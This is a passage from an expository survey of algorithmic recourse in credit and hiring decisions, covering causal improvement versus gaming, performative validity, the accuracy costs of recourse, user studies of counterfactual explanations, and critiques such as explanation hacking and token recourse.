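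Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, solve larger versions of this problem by matching applicants to lenders. They convert each cost c into a benefit, e^(−γc), where γ sets how quickly the benefit falls as the cost rises. The welfare gap is the total benefit if everyone could take their easiest option, minus the highest total that the available places allow. Moving bank B's loan to bank A would close the gap for Ana and Ben. If there are fewer places than applicants, moving places between lenders cannot close it. The method needs a central planner to assign applicants and sometimes to move capacity between lenders, which would be hard to arrange among competing banks.

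### Holding the lender to its advice

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose giving flipsets an expiry date, and the lender would have to honour its advice until then. The proposal is modelled on the ban on retroactive laws, which stops a state from punishing someone for an act that was legal at the time. Under a variant that applies the milder of the old and new rules, if the lender lowered the required margin to $800, Mario would need to cut his spending by only $300, even though the notice said $500.

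Wachter and colleagues had suggested something similar, a contract in which the organisation promises a favourable decision to anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain period. Ferrario and Loi point out that this suggestion doesn't specify the kind of contract or how it would work for a company whose customers request hundreds of explanations every six months.

Promises are also harder to keep when places are limited. A university would have to cap the number it made or reserve places for the people who received them.

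König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) argue in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that guaranteeing approval is "a binding commitment to misclassification" if the recommended changes don't make people any more likely to repay. The lender would have to keep making loans that it had good reason to think were mistakes. A promise of approval is therefore much easier to defend if following the advice makes people more likely to repay.

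### Improvement and gaming

König and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could game the model by taking cough drops, which would change its prediction but not whether they are infected. Getting vaccinated would count as improvement because it lowers the risk of infection. A standard flipset could recommend either, and would usually recommend whichever takes less effort.

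Research on strategic classification studies this problem from the organisation's side. It models classification as a game in which the lender chooses and announces a rule, anticipating that applicants will change their features if the benefit is worth the effort. Suppose everyone can make their margin look $300 larger by moving bills to a relative's account. Mario's lender could respond by raising the required margin to $1,300. Someone with a true margin of $1,100 would then have to move bills too, although they would have qualified under the old rule without doing so.

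In an example from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, software that analyses video interviews favours smiling, so an applicant can fake a smile and get the job without being any better at it.

A lender could also make its model rely less on features that people can game. König and colleagues reject this as the main solution, because such features can be highly predictive. A cough is useful evidence of Covid as long as nobody is trying to hide it. They change the advice instead. Earlier causal methods look for the easiest action a that satisfies

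P(ŷ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t,

where x is the person's current profile, do(a) means that they carry out the action, and ŷ = 1 means that the model approves them. Improvement-focused recourse replaces the model's decision with the real outcome:

P(y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

For a loan, y = 1 means the person would repay. The threshold t is the chance of success the person wants, such as 90%. Only the causes of repayment can change y, so the method never recommends changing something that is merely a sign of repayment.

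To estimate this probability for an individual, the lender needs every equation in the causal model. If it knows only which features cause which, it can use the average effect among people who match the applicant on features that the action doesn't change. For a vaccination, these could be people in the same postcode. This estimate is less precise because it ignores the person's symptoms, which the vaccination could affect.

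König and colleagues argue that any accurate classifier will accept applicants who have improved, so the advice should still work if the model changes. But they note that a classifier given only the new profile may miss an improvement that the lender predicted partly from the old one. They therefore propose that the lender consider both profiles when the person reapplies. The argument depends most on correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have.

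Recourse can be easy because a model can be gamed. If taking cough drops is enough to get a better prediction, nearly everybody can easily reverse a refusal. An audit would record that recourse is easy, just as it would if the change were an equally easy but real improvement. König and colleagues think gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

### When many people follow the same advice

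If enough people follow advice, they change the data on which the lender will train its next model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers tend to have a master's degree or to be active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company could tell a rejected applicant to get the degree or to post code more often. The degree teaches programming, so it will probably still count in an applicant's favor under future models. But people can use tools that post automatically every day. If many do, activity on GitHub will no longer distinguish good programmers, and the next model will give it no weight, so the advice to post more often will stop working.

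König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still approves every profile that the original approved, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that, if no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables, advice can fail this test for only two reasons. One is that following it changes an effect of the quality being predicted, as posting on GitHub does. The other is that the model or the advice uses such an effect as information, even if the advice is to change a cause of that quality.

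The latter is less obvious, but their example shows how it happens. Half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants also have a hidden trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45 with a degree or above 0.55 without one. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are. The model therefore rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less.

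Suppose they all get degrees. Only the 18% (0.10/0.55) with an autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, compared with 55% of the original graduates. Once people who followed the advice make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43% of all graduates in it are qualified. A model that requires a 50% chance of being qualified then rejects every graduate, including those who had their degrees from the start.

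The degree improves some people's qualifications, but it is poor advice for this group. A method that estimated each person's own chance of becoming qualified would get 18% and search for a better recommendation, while one that used the average for everyone who gets a degree would get 55% and recommend the degree.

König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes stays valid under either of two further assumptions. One is that the hidden influences are drawn afresh before each application, as a patient's mood might change from day to day. The other is that they stay the same but combine with the recorded features in a simple way, such as by addition, so that one can infer as much about them from the new profile as from the old one.

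They also ran simulations with five kinds of invented data and a model of college grades fitted to real records. In the college setting, when a third of the retraining data came from people who had followed the advice, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% under standard counterfactual explanations and earlier causal methods. Under improvement-focused advice, it didn't fall in any setting. But each setting had only one cause and one effect, and the researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change. The simulations are good evidence of what happens when advice leads people to game a model, but they don't show how often ordinary advice does so.

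Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when people take recommended actions that raise their predicted score, such as opening dummy credit card accounts, and the lender then retrains its model on the changed data. They look for a stable model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the data it has produced. The paper proves that repeated retraining gets close to a stable model if people's responses to the score are weak enough, but the proof doesn't guarantee this if they respond too strongly.

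The proof assumes a linear score, known causal links and an effort that grows with the square of the change. Under these assumptions, the best action is

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹Gw,

where κ is how strongly people respond, C describes the effort of each change, G describes how changes spread between features, and w contains the model's weights. The person's own profile doesn't appear in the formula, so everybody gets the same advice. There is no cutoff either, because the aim is to raise a score and not to reverse a refusal. On semi-synthetic and real credit data, Avasarala and colleagues found that accounting for causes reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. This is useful for designing a model, but it doesn't establish that a particular refused person would be approved.

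### More approvals and more mistakes

Recourse can succeed for the people who use it and still make a lender's decisions less accurate overall. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a classifier's risk, the share of its decisions that are wrong, with and without recourse. This measure counts refusing someone who would repay the same as approving someone who would default.

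Their main theorem has these conditions:

- The classifier makes as few errors as possible before anyone receives advice, which means it approves people who are at least 50% likely to repay.
- People exactly on the decision boundary have a 50% chance of repaying.
- The advice is the easiest change that gets approval, and effort grows steadily along the way, so people stop at the boundary.

The theorem covers two extreme cases. In the compliant case, people who move to the boundary become as likely to repay as the people already there. In the defiant case, their chance of repaying stays the same. Fokkema and colleagues avoid calling the defiant case gaming, because people may follow bad advice in good faith. They prove that risk rises in both cases if anyone who was refused follows the advice.

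The reason is that a good classifier is fairly sure about people far from its boundary and least sure about people on it. Take 100 refused people who each have a 10% chance of repaying:

| | Would repay | Would default | Decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recourse | 10 | 90 | Refuse all | 10 |
| After recourse, compliant | 50 | 50 | Approve all | 50 |
| After recourse, defiant | 10 | 90 | Approve all | 90 |

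In the compliant case, the general formula is

risk with recourse = risk without it + ½ · P(refused and follows the advice) − P(refused, follows the advice and would have repaid anyway).

In one example, good and bad borrowers are equally common, and each group has a bell-shaped distribution. The error rate rises from a little over 10% to about 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case.

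Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever risk rises. That is reasonable in the defiant case, where the lender makes 90 bad loans, but much less convincing in the compliant case, where 40 more people have become able to repay. There, the number of extra errors in the formula always equals the number of extra people who would repay. A 50% cutoff makes sense for a lender that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. Such a lender would break even on these 100 loans, as it did when it refused them all. Fifty of the borrowers could repay and 50 couldn't. Whether that is better than no loans depends on how much a loan helps and a default hurts, which an error rate doesn't measure.

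The result also depends on the 50% cutoff. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and refuses 100 people who each have a 70% chance. By the same count, refusing them produces 70 errors. If they all improve to 80% and get loans, the number of errors falls to 20. The theorem doesn't apply to this lender because its classifier wasn't minimising the number of errors.

Fokkema and colleagues extended the result to classifiers that are only close to optimal and tested it on simulated and real data. On US census records, recourse using the method of Wachter and colleagues raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21% to 30%, but lowered that of a model built from many decision trees from 15% to 5%. Risk rose in most of the tests on the census data and on home equity data. The results for the Give Me Some Credit dataset were too noisy to show whether it rose. Since nobody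 in these datasets had acted on any advice, the researchers used another model to simulate whether people would repay, and they assumed the compliant case throughout.

Accurate predictions and valid advice therefore don't always go together. In the compliant case, people with a given profile are as likely to repay as before, so the best retrained model keeps the same boundary and still accepts people who followed the advice, even though the lender makes more errors. In the defiant case, retraining can reduce errors, but only by refusing people who did what the lender told them to, which also raises the question of who is to blame.

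A lender that expects to offer recourse can move its boundary in advance. Suppose everyone can improve their margin by up to $500 and will do so if that gets them a loan. Mario's lender could raise its requirement from $1,000 to $1,500. Applicants with margins between $1,000 and $1,500, who used to qualify immediately, would now have to follow a flipset first. Mario, whose margin is $500, could reach only $1,000 and would still be refused. The same people would get loans as without recourse.

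Fokkema and colleagues prove that in the defiant case this strategy restores the lender's original accuracy, so the only effect of recourse is extra work for everyone. In the compliant case it can make the lender more accurate than before, because some borrowers have to become safer before they get their loans. Both results assume that the lender can move its boundary to cancel the effect of recourse exactly, which requires knowing how far people will go. They conclude that recourse doesn't help reliably enough for organisations to adopt it widely. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a lender can offer every refused applicant a correct flipset and still set its rule so that nobody gets a loan through recourse that they would not have had anyway.

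## Studies with people: what refused applicants want and can use

Simulations of recourse rely on assumptions about how applicants respond to advice. Researchers have tested some of them by giving people an imaginary refusal with reasons or advice, then recording what they understand, plan and feel.

### Reasons or a path

US lenders tell refused applicants why they fell short, while most recourse methods identify changes that would reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compared the two approaches. Participants acted as career counsellors for students an employer had turned down for an internship. Each student's CV showed four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. Participants read the employer's feedback and chose up to four courses, each of which added one star to a skill, from a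 timetable covering three semesters. They earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner, since these students were struggling to pay their rent.

The feedback did not account for the timetable. The employer's hidden rule gave 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 points for a star in each of the four skills. For a student 2.1 points short, a counterfactual might recommend two courses in the top skill and one in the second, which adds 2.1. But if the college offers the top skill only in the second and third semesters, that plan takes three semesters. One course in the top skill, two in the second and one in the third also add 2.1 points, and could fit into two semesters.

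Each of the three experiments compared a different format with a list of the three most important skills. The table gives the other format's result first and the list's second. The numbers of semesters are averages for successful plans when the timetable conflicted with the feedback.

| Format compared with the list | Students accepted | Semesters needed | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
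| One counterfactual (100 people) | 78.5%, 77.2% | 2.90, 2.47 | 74%, 26% |
| Bar chart of the skills' importance (100 people) | 81.0%, 79.2% | 2.62, 2.52 | 76%, 24% |
| Two counterfactuals (102 people) | 88.1%, 72.3% | 2.95, 2.36 | 75%, 25% |

With one counterfactual, students were accepted about as often as with the list, but later. Every successful plan took two or three semesters. The average with one counterfactual was 2.90, so about nine in ten of those plans took three semesters, compared with just under half with the list. Most participants given the counterfactual followed it closely, while those given the list paid more attention to time.

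Upadhyay and colleagues built the conflict into the task, so the figures don't show how often advice clashes with people's lives. They do show that people tend to follow a specific suggestion even when a better plan exists. Offering two counterfactuals raised the success rate whatever the timetable. Students also got in sooner than with the list if one of the two suggestions fitted into two semesters, but they waited longer if neither did. In that case, whether two counterfactuals are better than the list depends on whether another semester or another refusal would be worse for the student.

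The lists in the experiments ranked skills by their true weight in the employer's rule, but a US lender can choose the reasons in its notices by comparing the applicant with an average. The experiments therefore don't show that lenders' notices are useful.

In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative over the list, even when it led to slower plans. Similarly, *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them more, even though counterfactuals didn't help them predict a system's decisions any better. People's satisfaction with advice is therefore weak evidence that it helps them get approved.

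### Exact targets and ranges

A counterfactual usually gives one target value for each feature, but a lender could give ranges instead. Rather than a target income of $3,000 and spending of $2,000, Mario could be given an income range of $3,000 to $3,300 and a spending range of $1,500 to $2,000. Every combination within these ranges leaves a margin of at least $1,000, so he would also know how much his income and spending could vary without him losing the loan.

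VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested both ranges and single targets on 252 US adults who imagined that a bank had refused them a loan. Each person saw one version, as a table, a sentence or a chart, and then answered 12 questions about which change was most likely to get an application approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application was most likely to cause a refusal if it changed slightly. People shown ranges answered 9.2 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people shown single targets. The layout had no clear effect on understanding, though people shown charts finished about two minutes faster than those shown sentences.

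Some of this difference is unsurprising, because ranges contain more information and many of the questions were about values other than the exact target. But 45 of the 125 people with single targets judged an application by how close it came to the target. This is risky because an application can be very close and still be on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

People still wanted reasons when the advice was clear. In their written answers, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the system recommended the values it did, especially when it advised them to borrow more to get approved. A few suspected that the system was "predatory" or "sketchy".

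### Computed cost and felt effort

Recourse methods usually recommend the smallest change that works, assuming that people will find it most acceptable and easiest to carry out. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. The participants submitted their details, including education, job, working hours and English test score. Two weeks later, they received an imaginary refusal and five plans, each based on the profile of a real person with a higher income.

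Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each plan reasonably explained the refusal and whether they would carry it out. Tominaga and colleagues compared these ratings with the number of features a plan changed and the total size of the changes. They excluded evaluations of plans that the participant said were impossible, which left 1,738 evaluations.

Participants found smaller plans no more acceptable as explanations than larger ones. They were most willing to act on the smallest plans, and their willingness fell as plans grew, then levelled off. Computed cost therefore helped separate easy plans from hard ones, but it couldn't predict which of two hard plans people would be more willing to try. This is a problem for comparisons of average cost between groups, because a large difference in cost between two hard plans may have little effect on whether anyone attempts them.

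The participants' written comments help to explain the results. Some doubted that a trivial difference could have caused a refusal. One responded "That's it?" to a plan whose only change was a university degree in place of a junior college education. Others took a long list of changes as a fair judgment of themselves. One participant, whose plan included a doctorate and two side jobs, accepted it "because I realize how much I'm not enough".

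The doubters were right, because none of the listed features had caused the refusal. The experiment's hidden rule rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's annual income, and every participant had asked for a third of theirs. Tominaga and colleagues kept income out of the plans so that people would react to a variety of changes. The experiment is a fair test of how people react to large and small plans, but not of how they react to true explanations. It also shows that some people will accept irrelevant differences as the reason for a refusal and blame themselves for those differences.

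### Tools that ask about preferences

*GAM Coach* (2023) presents an interactive tool that lets people shape the advice. They can mark each feature as anything from very easy to impossible to change, set the range of values they would accept, limit the number of changes, and ask for new plans. In its user study, 41 US crowdworkers each chose a refused loan application they could imagine being their own, then used the tool until they found a plan they liked.

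Of the 41 people, 33 chose plans that reflected their own settings and 8 chose plans from the initial batch. A typical participant saw about 15 plans in under nine minutes. The chosen plans changed two features on average, most often the loan amount. People disagreed about how easy it was to change. Six of the chosen plans came from settings that treated the loan amount as very easy to change, and nine came from settings that treated it as impossible. This supports Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's view that whether a feature is actionable often depends on the person.

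Among participants who set acceptable ranges, 88% adjusted a range right after setting it, and 28% of those who set difficulty levels adjusted a level. Some were probably learning how the controls worked, but people may also need to see a few plans before they can say what they would accept. This is a reason for caution about the proposal by Budde and colleagues to collect such limits before showing any advice.

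Many participants wanted to explore the model as well as get a plan. Although the task didn't require it, 32 of them entered hypothetical values to see how the decision would change. About 60% of the features they tested were not in the plans offered. This suggests that people would use the kind of "what if" access that Stewart and others propose as a legal right.

The experiment had no comparison group that received fixed advice, and a tutorial had taught participants how to use the controls. It is good evidence that people can use such a tool and that their preferences differ, but weaker evidence that the tool leads to better choices, because participants were guessing at an imaginary borrower's limits and nobody had to carry out a plan.

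### What people ask for after a refusal

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied which safeguards matter to people. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, whose bank loan application had failed. The story varied at random in whether the bank explained the decision, whether a human oversaw the system, whether Kim could contest the result, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday.

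Explanations made people rate the bank's information as fairer, and a right to contest made them rate its procedure as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. But in free-text answers, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, such as a chance to talk to a bank employee or a person to handle borderline cases. They may have wanted somebody Kim could deal with, rather than a supervisor in the background.

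Of the 133 people whose version had no explanation, 115 said the bank should give detailed reasons and 34 said it should suggest another course of action. Of the 134 who read an explanation, 70 praised its detail and 21 valued the information that Kim could act on, while 51 wanted to know more about the process or the system. We can't rank the remedies from these numbers, because people tended to ask for what their version lacked and nobody had to choose between remedies. The story also contained no error in Kim's records, so the responses don't show how much people value having an error corrected.

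People felt that Kim had little say, even with a right to contest. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without such a right, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which none of the appeal designs improved judgements of fairness.

### Whether advice makes a refusal seem fairer

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had refused them a home loan. One letter gave no explanation. Two gave a reason, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The other two said the applicant would have a better chance in future with 10% more income or a loan 10% smaller. Participants rated every letter from 1 to 5, with these average results:

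| | No explanation | Reason | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the decision | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Appeal of the bank as a lender | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The bank refused the loan in every letter, but people judged the decision fairer when it gave a reason, and slightly fairer still when it gave advice. Part of the improvement may be justified, since telling people where they stand treats them better. But the ratings of the procedure included a question about whether it was free of bias, and none of the letters contained evidence on that.

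This gives some support to the worry that recourse could pacify people, but it doesn't settle the matter, because no letter described a plainly unfair refusal. A direct test would give people both sound and discriminatory refusals, with and without advice. If advice improved their opinion of both equally, that would be strong evidence that it can hide a wrong. The effect of advice alone is also uncertain, because the letters with advice contained more information than the letters with reasons.

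Advice that was easier to follow didn't always make a better impression. Participants thought it would be easier to borrow 10% less than to earn 10% more, but they found the bank that suggested a smaller loan less attractive. Langer and Valera suggest that this was because participants had imagined needing the full amount.

### Imaginary refusals and real ones

Hypothetical tasks are useful for comparing notices, because researchers can assign formats at random and check whether people understand them. A notice that confuses participants in a quiet online task will probably also confuse people dealing with a real refusal. But the tasks can't show whether somebody would spend a year paying off debts to qualify, or how they would weigh that against other commitments. Participants risk only a small bonus and can stop thinking about the loan when the survey ends. The tasks could make advice seem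 either more or less effective than it is. Langer and Valera suspect that advice might have a stronger effect on people who really need the loan.

They also warn that people may react especially badly if they follow advice and are still refused. None of these experiments could test this, because none followed real refused applicants until they received a second decision. A lender could test it by adding a flipset to a random half of its refusal notices, then comparing how many people in each half reapply, get approved and repay. Credit counsellors and online score simulators already advise people on improving their credit, so their records could also help, though people who seek such advice may be more determined than those who don't.

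Real-world evidence is easier to find for disputes than for recourse. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real cases in which people or organisations made demands of those responsible for an AI system. Some cases concern individual decisions, and others concern matters such as copyright or employers' contracts. Individuals who had suffered direct harm usually complained or sued, while advocacy groups helped to coordinate cases and attract attention. The organisations being challenged sometimes denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the ways to complain, or made concessions that delayed further change.

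Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their collection can't show how often an ordinary appeal succeeds. It does show that the organisation may fight back, which Kim's story leaves out. Successes were often partial or reversible, and Pi and colleagues advise people who win a concession to keep up the pressure until the organisation carries it out.

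## Objections: recourse that is token, cheap or a way to shift blame

Critics worry that organisations will use recourse to avoid having their decisions challenged. Telling refused people what to change gives them something to do other than complain.

### A path that hides discrimination

Gupta and colleagues warn in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* that an organisation could provide "token recourse to one group whilst covertly discriminating". They imagine a lender that tells a small-business applicant with a low credit score to try to double their net worth, but tells applicants from another group to take an inexpensive course in money management. Everyone gets a flipset, but only applicants in the second group can probably use theirs.

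Discrimination is harder to spot when the advice works. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender called Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. He refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. But Bob had also found that the model would have approved her first application if she had been a man. His advice was true, feasible and successful, so Alice had recourse under the formal definition, even though she had to wait two years for a loan that a man with the same record would have got immediately.

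A lender can also leave one group with little usable recourse without noticing. Budde and colleagues tested this with simulated loan applicants whose race they assigned at random, so it was unrelated to income or any other feature. Each applicant could change only two of four features. Most white applicants could change their income and savings, while most non-white applicants could change only the size and length of the loan. These limits alone produced racial gaps in how much effort the advice required and how plausible it was, and non-white women were affected most. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four features would have missed these gaps. The researchers invented the limits, so the simulation doesn't show what real applicants face.

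Gupta and colleagues would respond to token recourse by equalizing recourse between groups. But their measure averages refused people's distances from the decision boundary, so equalizing it wouldn't reliably reveal whether Alice's gender counted against her or which features each applicant could change.

### Changes that are too hard to recommend

Gupta and colleagues accept that "recourse might not be cheap" and insist only that it should not be inherently infeasible. That standard allows many changes that a person could make but nobody could reasonably expect of them, such as risky eye surgery for a would-be pilot. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recommending the surgery suggests that would-be pilots who decline it have only themselves to blame.

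Venkatasubramanian and Alfano take this kind of self-blame seriously because the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have linked despair to rising deaths from overdoses, suicide and alcohol among middle-aged white Americans. That research doesn't concern algorithmic advice, so it can't show that a flipset causes such harm. The study by Tominaga and colleagues is more relevant, since some participants blamed themselves for what was on their lists.

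Their remedy is the limit on difficulty mentioned earlier, a ceiling above which the organisation describes the easiest change but doesn't recommend it. For the pilot, the notice might read:

> We don't think there is a reasonable way for you to reverse this decision. The easiest way would be laser surgery, which carries risks. You are free to consider it, but it may be too much to ask.

The organisation can then count how often it sends this notice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that a high count would point to problems across society that need structural reform.

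However, the count depends on the ceiling. In the earlier example of unequal distances, the refused members of group A need up to $1,000 more a month and those of group B up to $4,000, spread evenly in both cases. The share of each group above the ceiling would be:

| Ceiling, in extra monthly income | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50% | 87.5% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 75% |
| $2,000 | 0% | 50% |
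| $4,000 | 0% | 0% |

A lender that set its own ceiling could hide the problem by choosing $4,000. Publishing the count at several ceilings would be safer, as would letting the panels of stakeholders and experts that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want for judging actionability also set the ceiling. Even then, a high count needs interpretation. Many would-be pilots may reach the ceiling simply because flying requires good eyesight.

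### Advice is cheap for the organisation

An organisation can offer recourse with almost no effort, even when acting on it is hard for the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains why businesses like explanations that mention only a few features. A business can keep its model as complicated as it likes, avoid disclosing it, generate the explanations automatically and apparently satisfy the law. It gets these benefits even if no applicant is ever approved.

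The software that Ustun and colleagues tested computes an action in less than a tenth of a second, while a human review takes a trained employee's time. A lender under pressure to treat refused people better therefore has a financial reason to send flipsets instead of reviewing more cases or fixing a model that refuses good borrowers.

If one sentence of advice gets Mario his loan, it doesn't matter how little the lender spent on it. The danger is that the organisation will treat advice as a replacement for review or reform, and applicants may not object. In Langer and Valera's experiment, people judged a refusal slightly fairer when it came with advice than when it came with a reason.

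Huang and Grote caution against treating counterfactual explanations as "a low-cost, standalone solution". They would also fund caseworkers, whom they compare to a doctor seeing a patient with unexplained headaches. The patient knows their own life but may not know which part of it is relevant, and a good doctor knows what to ask. Kyle Behm knew he had bipolar disorder, but he might not have realised it mattered to a personality test for a service job. A caseworker could have suggested checking how the test affected the decision, whereas a flipset would only have told him which result to change.

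### Who takes the blame

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that advice can also deflect responsibility, using the example of an apartment fire. To fill in the details, suppose the fire started in wiring the landlord had failed to repair, and the tenant could have put it out with an extinguisher. "Your home would have survived if you had owned an extinguisher" is true and gives the tenant something useful to do in future. But a landlord who mentions only the extinguisher draws attention away from the wiring and toward what the tenant failed to do.

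Teresa Wagner lost a bonus because of test scores in subjects she didn't teach. Tennessee could have shifted the blame to her by advising her on how to raise her school's average. The advice might have been accurate, but the fault lay in how the state evaluated her. Huang and Grote, drawing on Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, point out that recourse puts the burden of change on the refused person, which is misleading when the decision itself is morally wrong. Budde and colleagues add that people may take the blame for failing to reverse a decision when they could use none of the options they received.

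Recommending a change doesn't have to imply blame. A doctor can prescribe physiotherapy to somebody hit by a drunk driver without suggesting that the crash was the patient's fault. Unlike the doctor, who had no part in the crash, a lender is giving advice about its own decision, so it benefits if the applicant thinks about their spending instead of the lender's rule. The lender could reduce the risk of shifting blame by stating its own part in the refusal, just as the landlord could admit to neglecting the wiring and still recommend an extinguisher.

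### Choosing the convenient explanation

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when an organisation chooses, from many true explanations, the one that suits it. Wachter and colleagues had already acknowledged that one decision can have many counterfactuals and that the right choice among them depends on the case. In the earlier example of the 65-year-old, a bank that mentions debt but not age can mislead the applicant without saying anything false.

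Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a statistically significant result. The researcher may have done that analysis correctly, but readers can't judge it properly without knowing about the others.

Hinns and colleagues turn the idea into a definition. An organisation has cherry-picked an explanation if its own rule for ranking explanations would have put a different one first. They illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job and whom a model refuses a loan. Any of these five profiles would get approved:

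| Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance from her profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | Man | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| €26,000 | Woman | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| €35,000 | Man | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| €30,000 | Woman | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| €30,000 | Man | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

Suppose the lender's rule is to report the profile that changes the fewest features. It should then report the €28,000 profile, which suggests that her gender counted against her. To hide this, the lender can look at the list and then announce that it ranks explanations by distance, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The €26,000 profile is then the closest by 0.02. Researchers commonly use both rules, so the choice doesn't look suspicious.

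An outside auditor would struggle to detect cherry-picked explanations. Hinns and colleagues considered auditors with full access to the procedure for generating explanations, with partial access, and with only the explanations themselves. They found that detection was extremely limited in practice, and that even with full access, cherry-picked explanations could be hard to distinguish from honest ones. Legitimate choices of method and settings often affected the usual measures of quality more than cherry-picking did. Reproducing an explanation shows that the stated procedure can generate it, but not that the lender chose the procedure before seeing the results.

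Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standards and limits on the procedure more than detecting abuse afterwards. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use pre-registration, where researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, as a model. A lender would commit to a way of choosing explanations before using it on applicants. If it had committed to choosing the explanation that changes the fewest features, it couldn't have switched to choosing the one closest to the applicant's data.

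Pre-registration prevents a lender from picking explanations case by case, but it doesn't prevent a general policy of leaving out protected characteristics. A lender could openly commit to mentioning only features that applicants can change, as recourse methods normally do. It would then never report a profile with a different gender, while following its published rule every time.

### Putting understanding first

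Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue instead that an explanation should aim to help people understand the decision, with advice as an addition. This standard gives the organisation fewer explanations to choose from, because many different changes may reverse a refusal but fewer of them show what the refusal mainly depended on.

For an ordinary refusal like Mario's, under a simple and lawful rule, this might change little except the order of the letter's contents. It matters much more when the organisation would prefer to hide its main reason. Somebody still has to decide how to measure which reason was the main one, and methods disagree about that too. Hinns and colleagues cite research in which SHAP and LIME produced explanations that looked unbiased for a model that treated people in a biased way.

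Understanding the main reason for a decision may also not be enough for an appeal. The employer rejected Kenji mainly for lack of experience, but he had grounds to challenge the decision because of race. Huang and Grote propose that a counterfactual can support a challenge if it involves a feature the organisation should not have used and the decision depends on that feature robustly enough to justify a review. Letting applicants query the model themselves would also make explanation hacking harder, because the organisation would have less control over which explanations they get.

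In *Beyond Transparency*, which is about governments, Pamuk argues that counterfactual explanations given to individuals promise to empower them but create problematic relationships of dependence. Pamuk proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power. Public scrutiny could lead to a better rule for everyone, which advice to one applicant rarely does. But it works slowly, and a person whose benefits have stopped needs to know what to do this month.

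### Assumptions behind the advice

Advice can fail people even if the organisation chooses it honestly. Barocas and colleagues identify four easily overlooked assumptions in both counterfactual explanations and the principal reasons that US lenders must give.

One assumption behind recourse is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and requires a total of at least 60. Someone who earns $50,000 after three years has 56, so the lender advises them to earn $4,000 more. If they move to a new job that pays $54,000, their years in the job reset to zero and their total falls to 54. If they stay another year and get a raise of only $2,000, their total is 52 + 8 = 60 and they qualify. Both are ways to earn more, so advice to increase income doesn't identify which action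 the applicant should take.

Another assumption is that the data can show how hard a change in one feature is compared with a change in another. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while another's might make it equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either lender by earning $8,000 more or staying in their job one more year. The first lender would count the raise as 1.6 years and recommend staying. The second would count it as 0.8 years and recommend the raise. The recommendations differ because the lenders' data differ, and neither lender's data measure which change is easier for this applicant.

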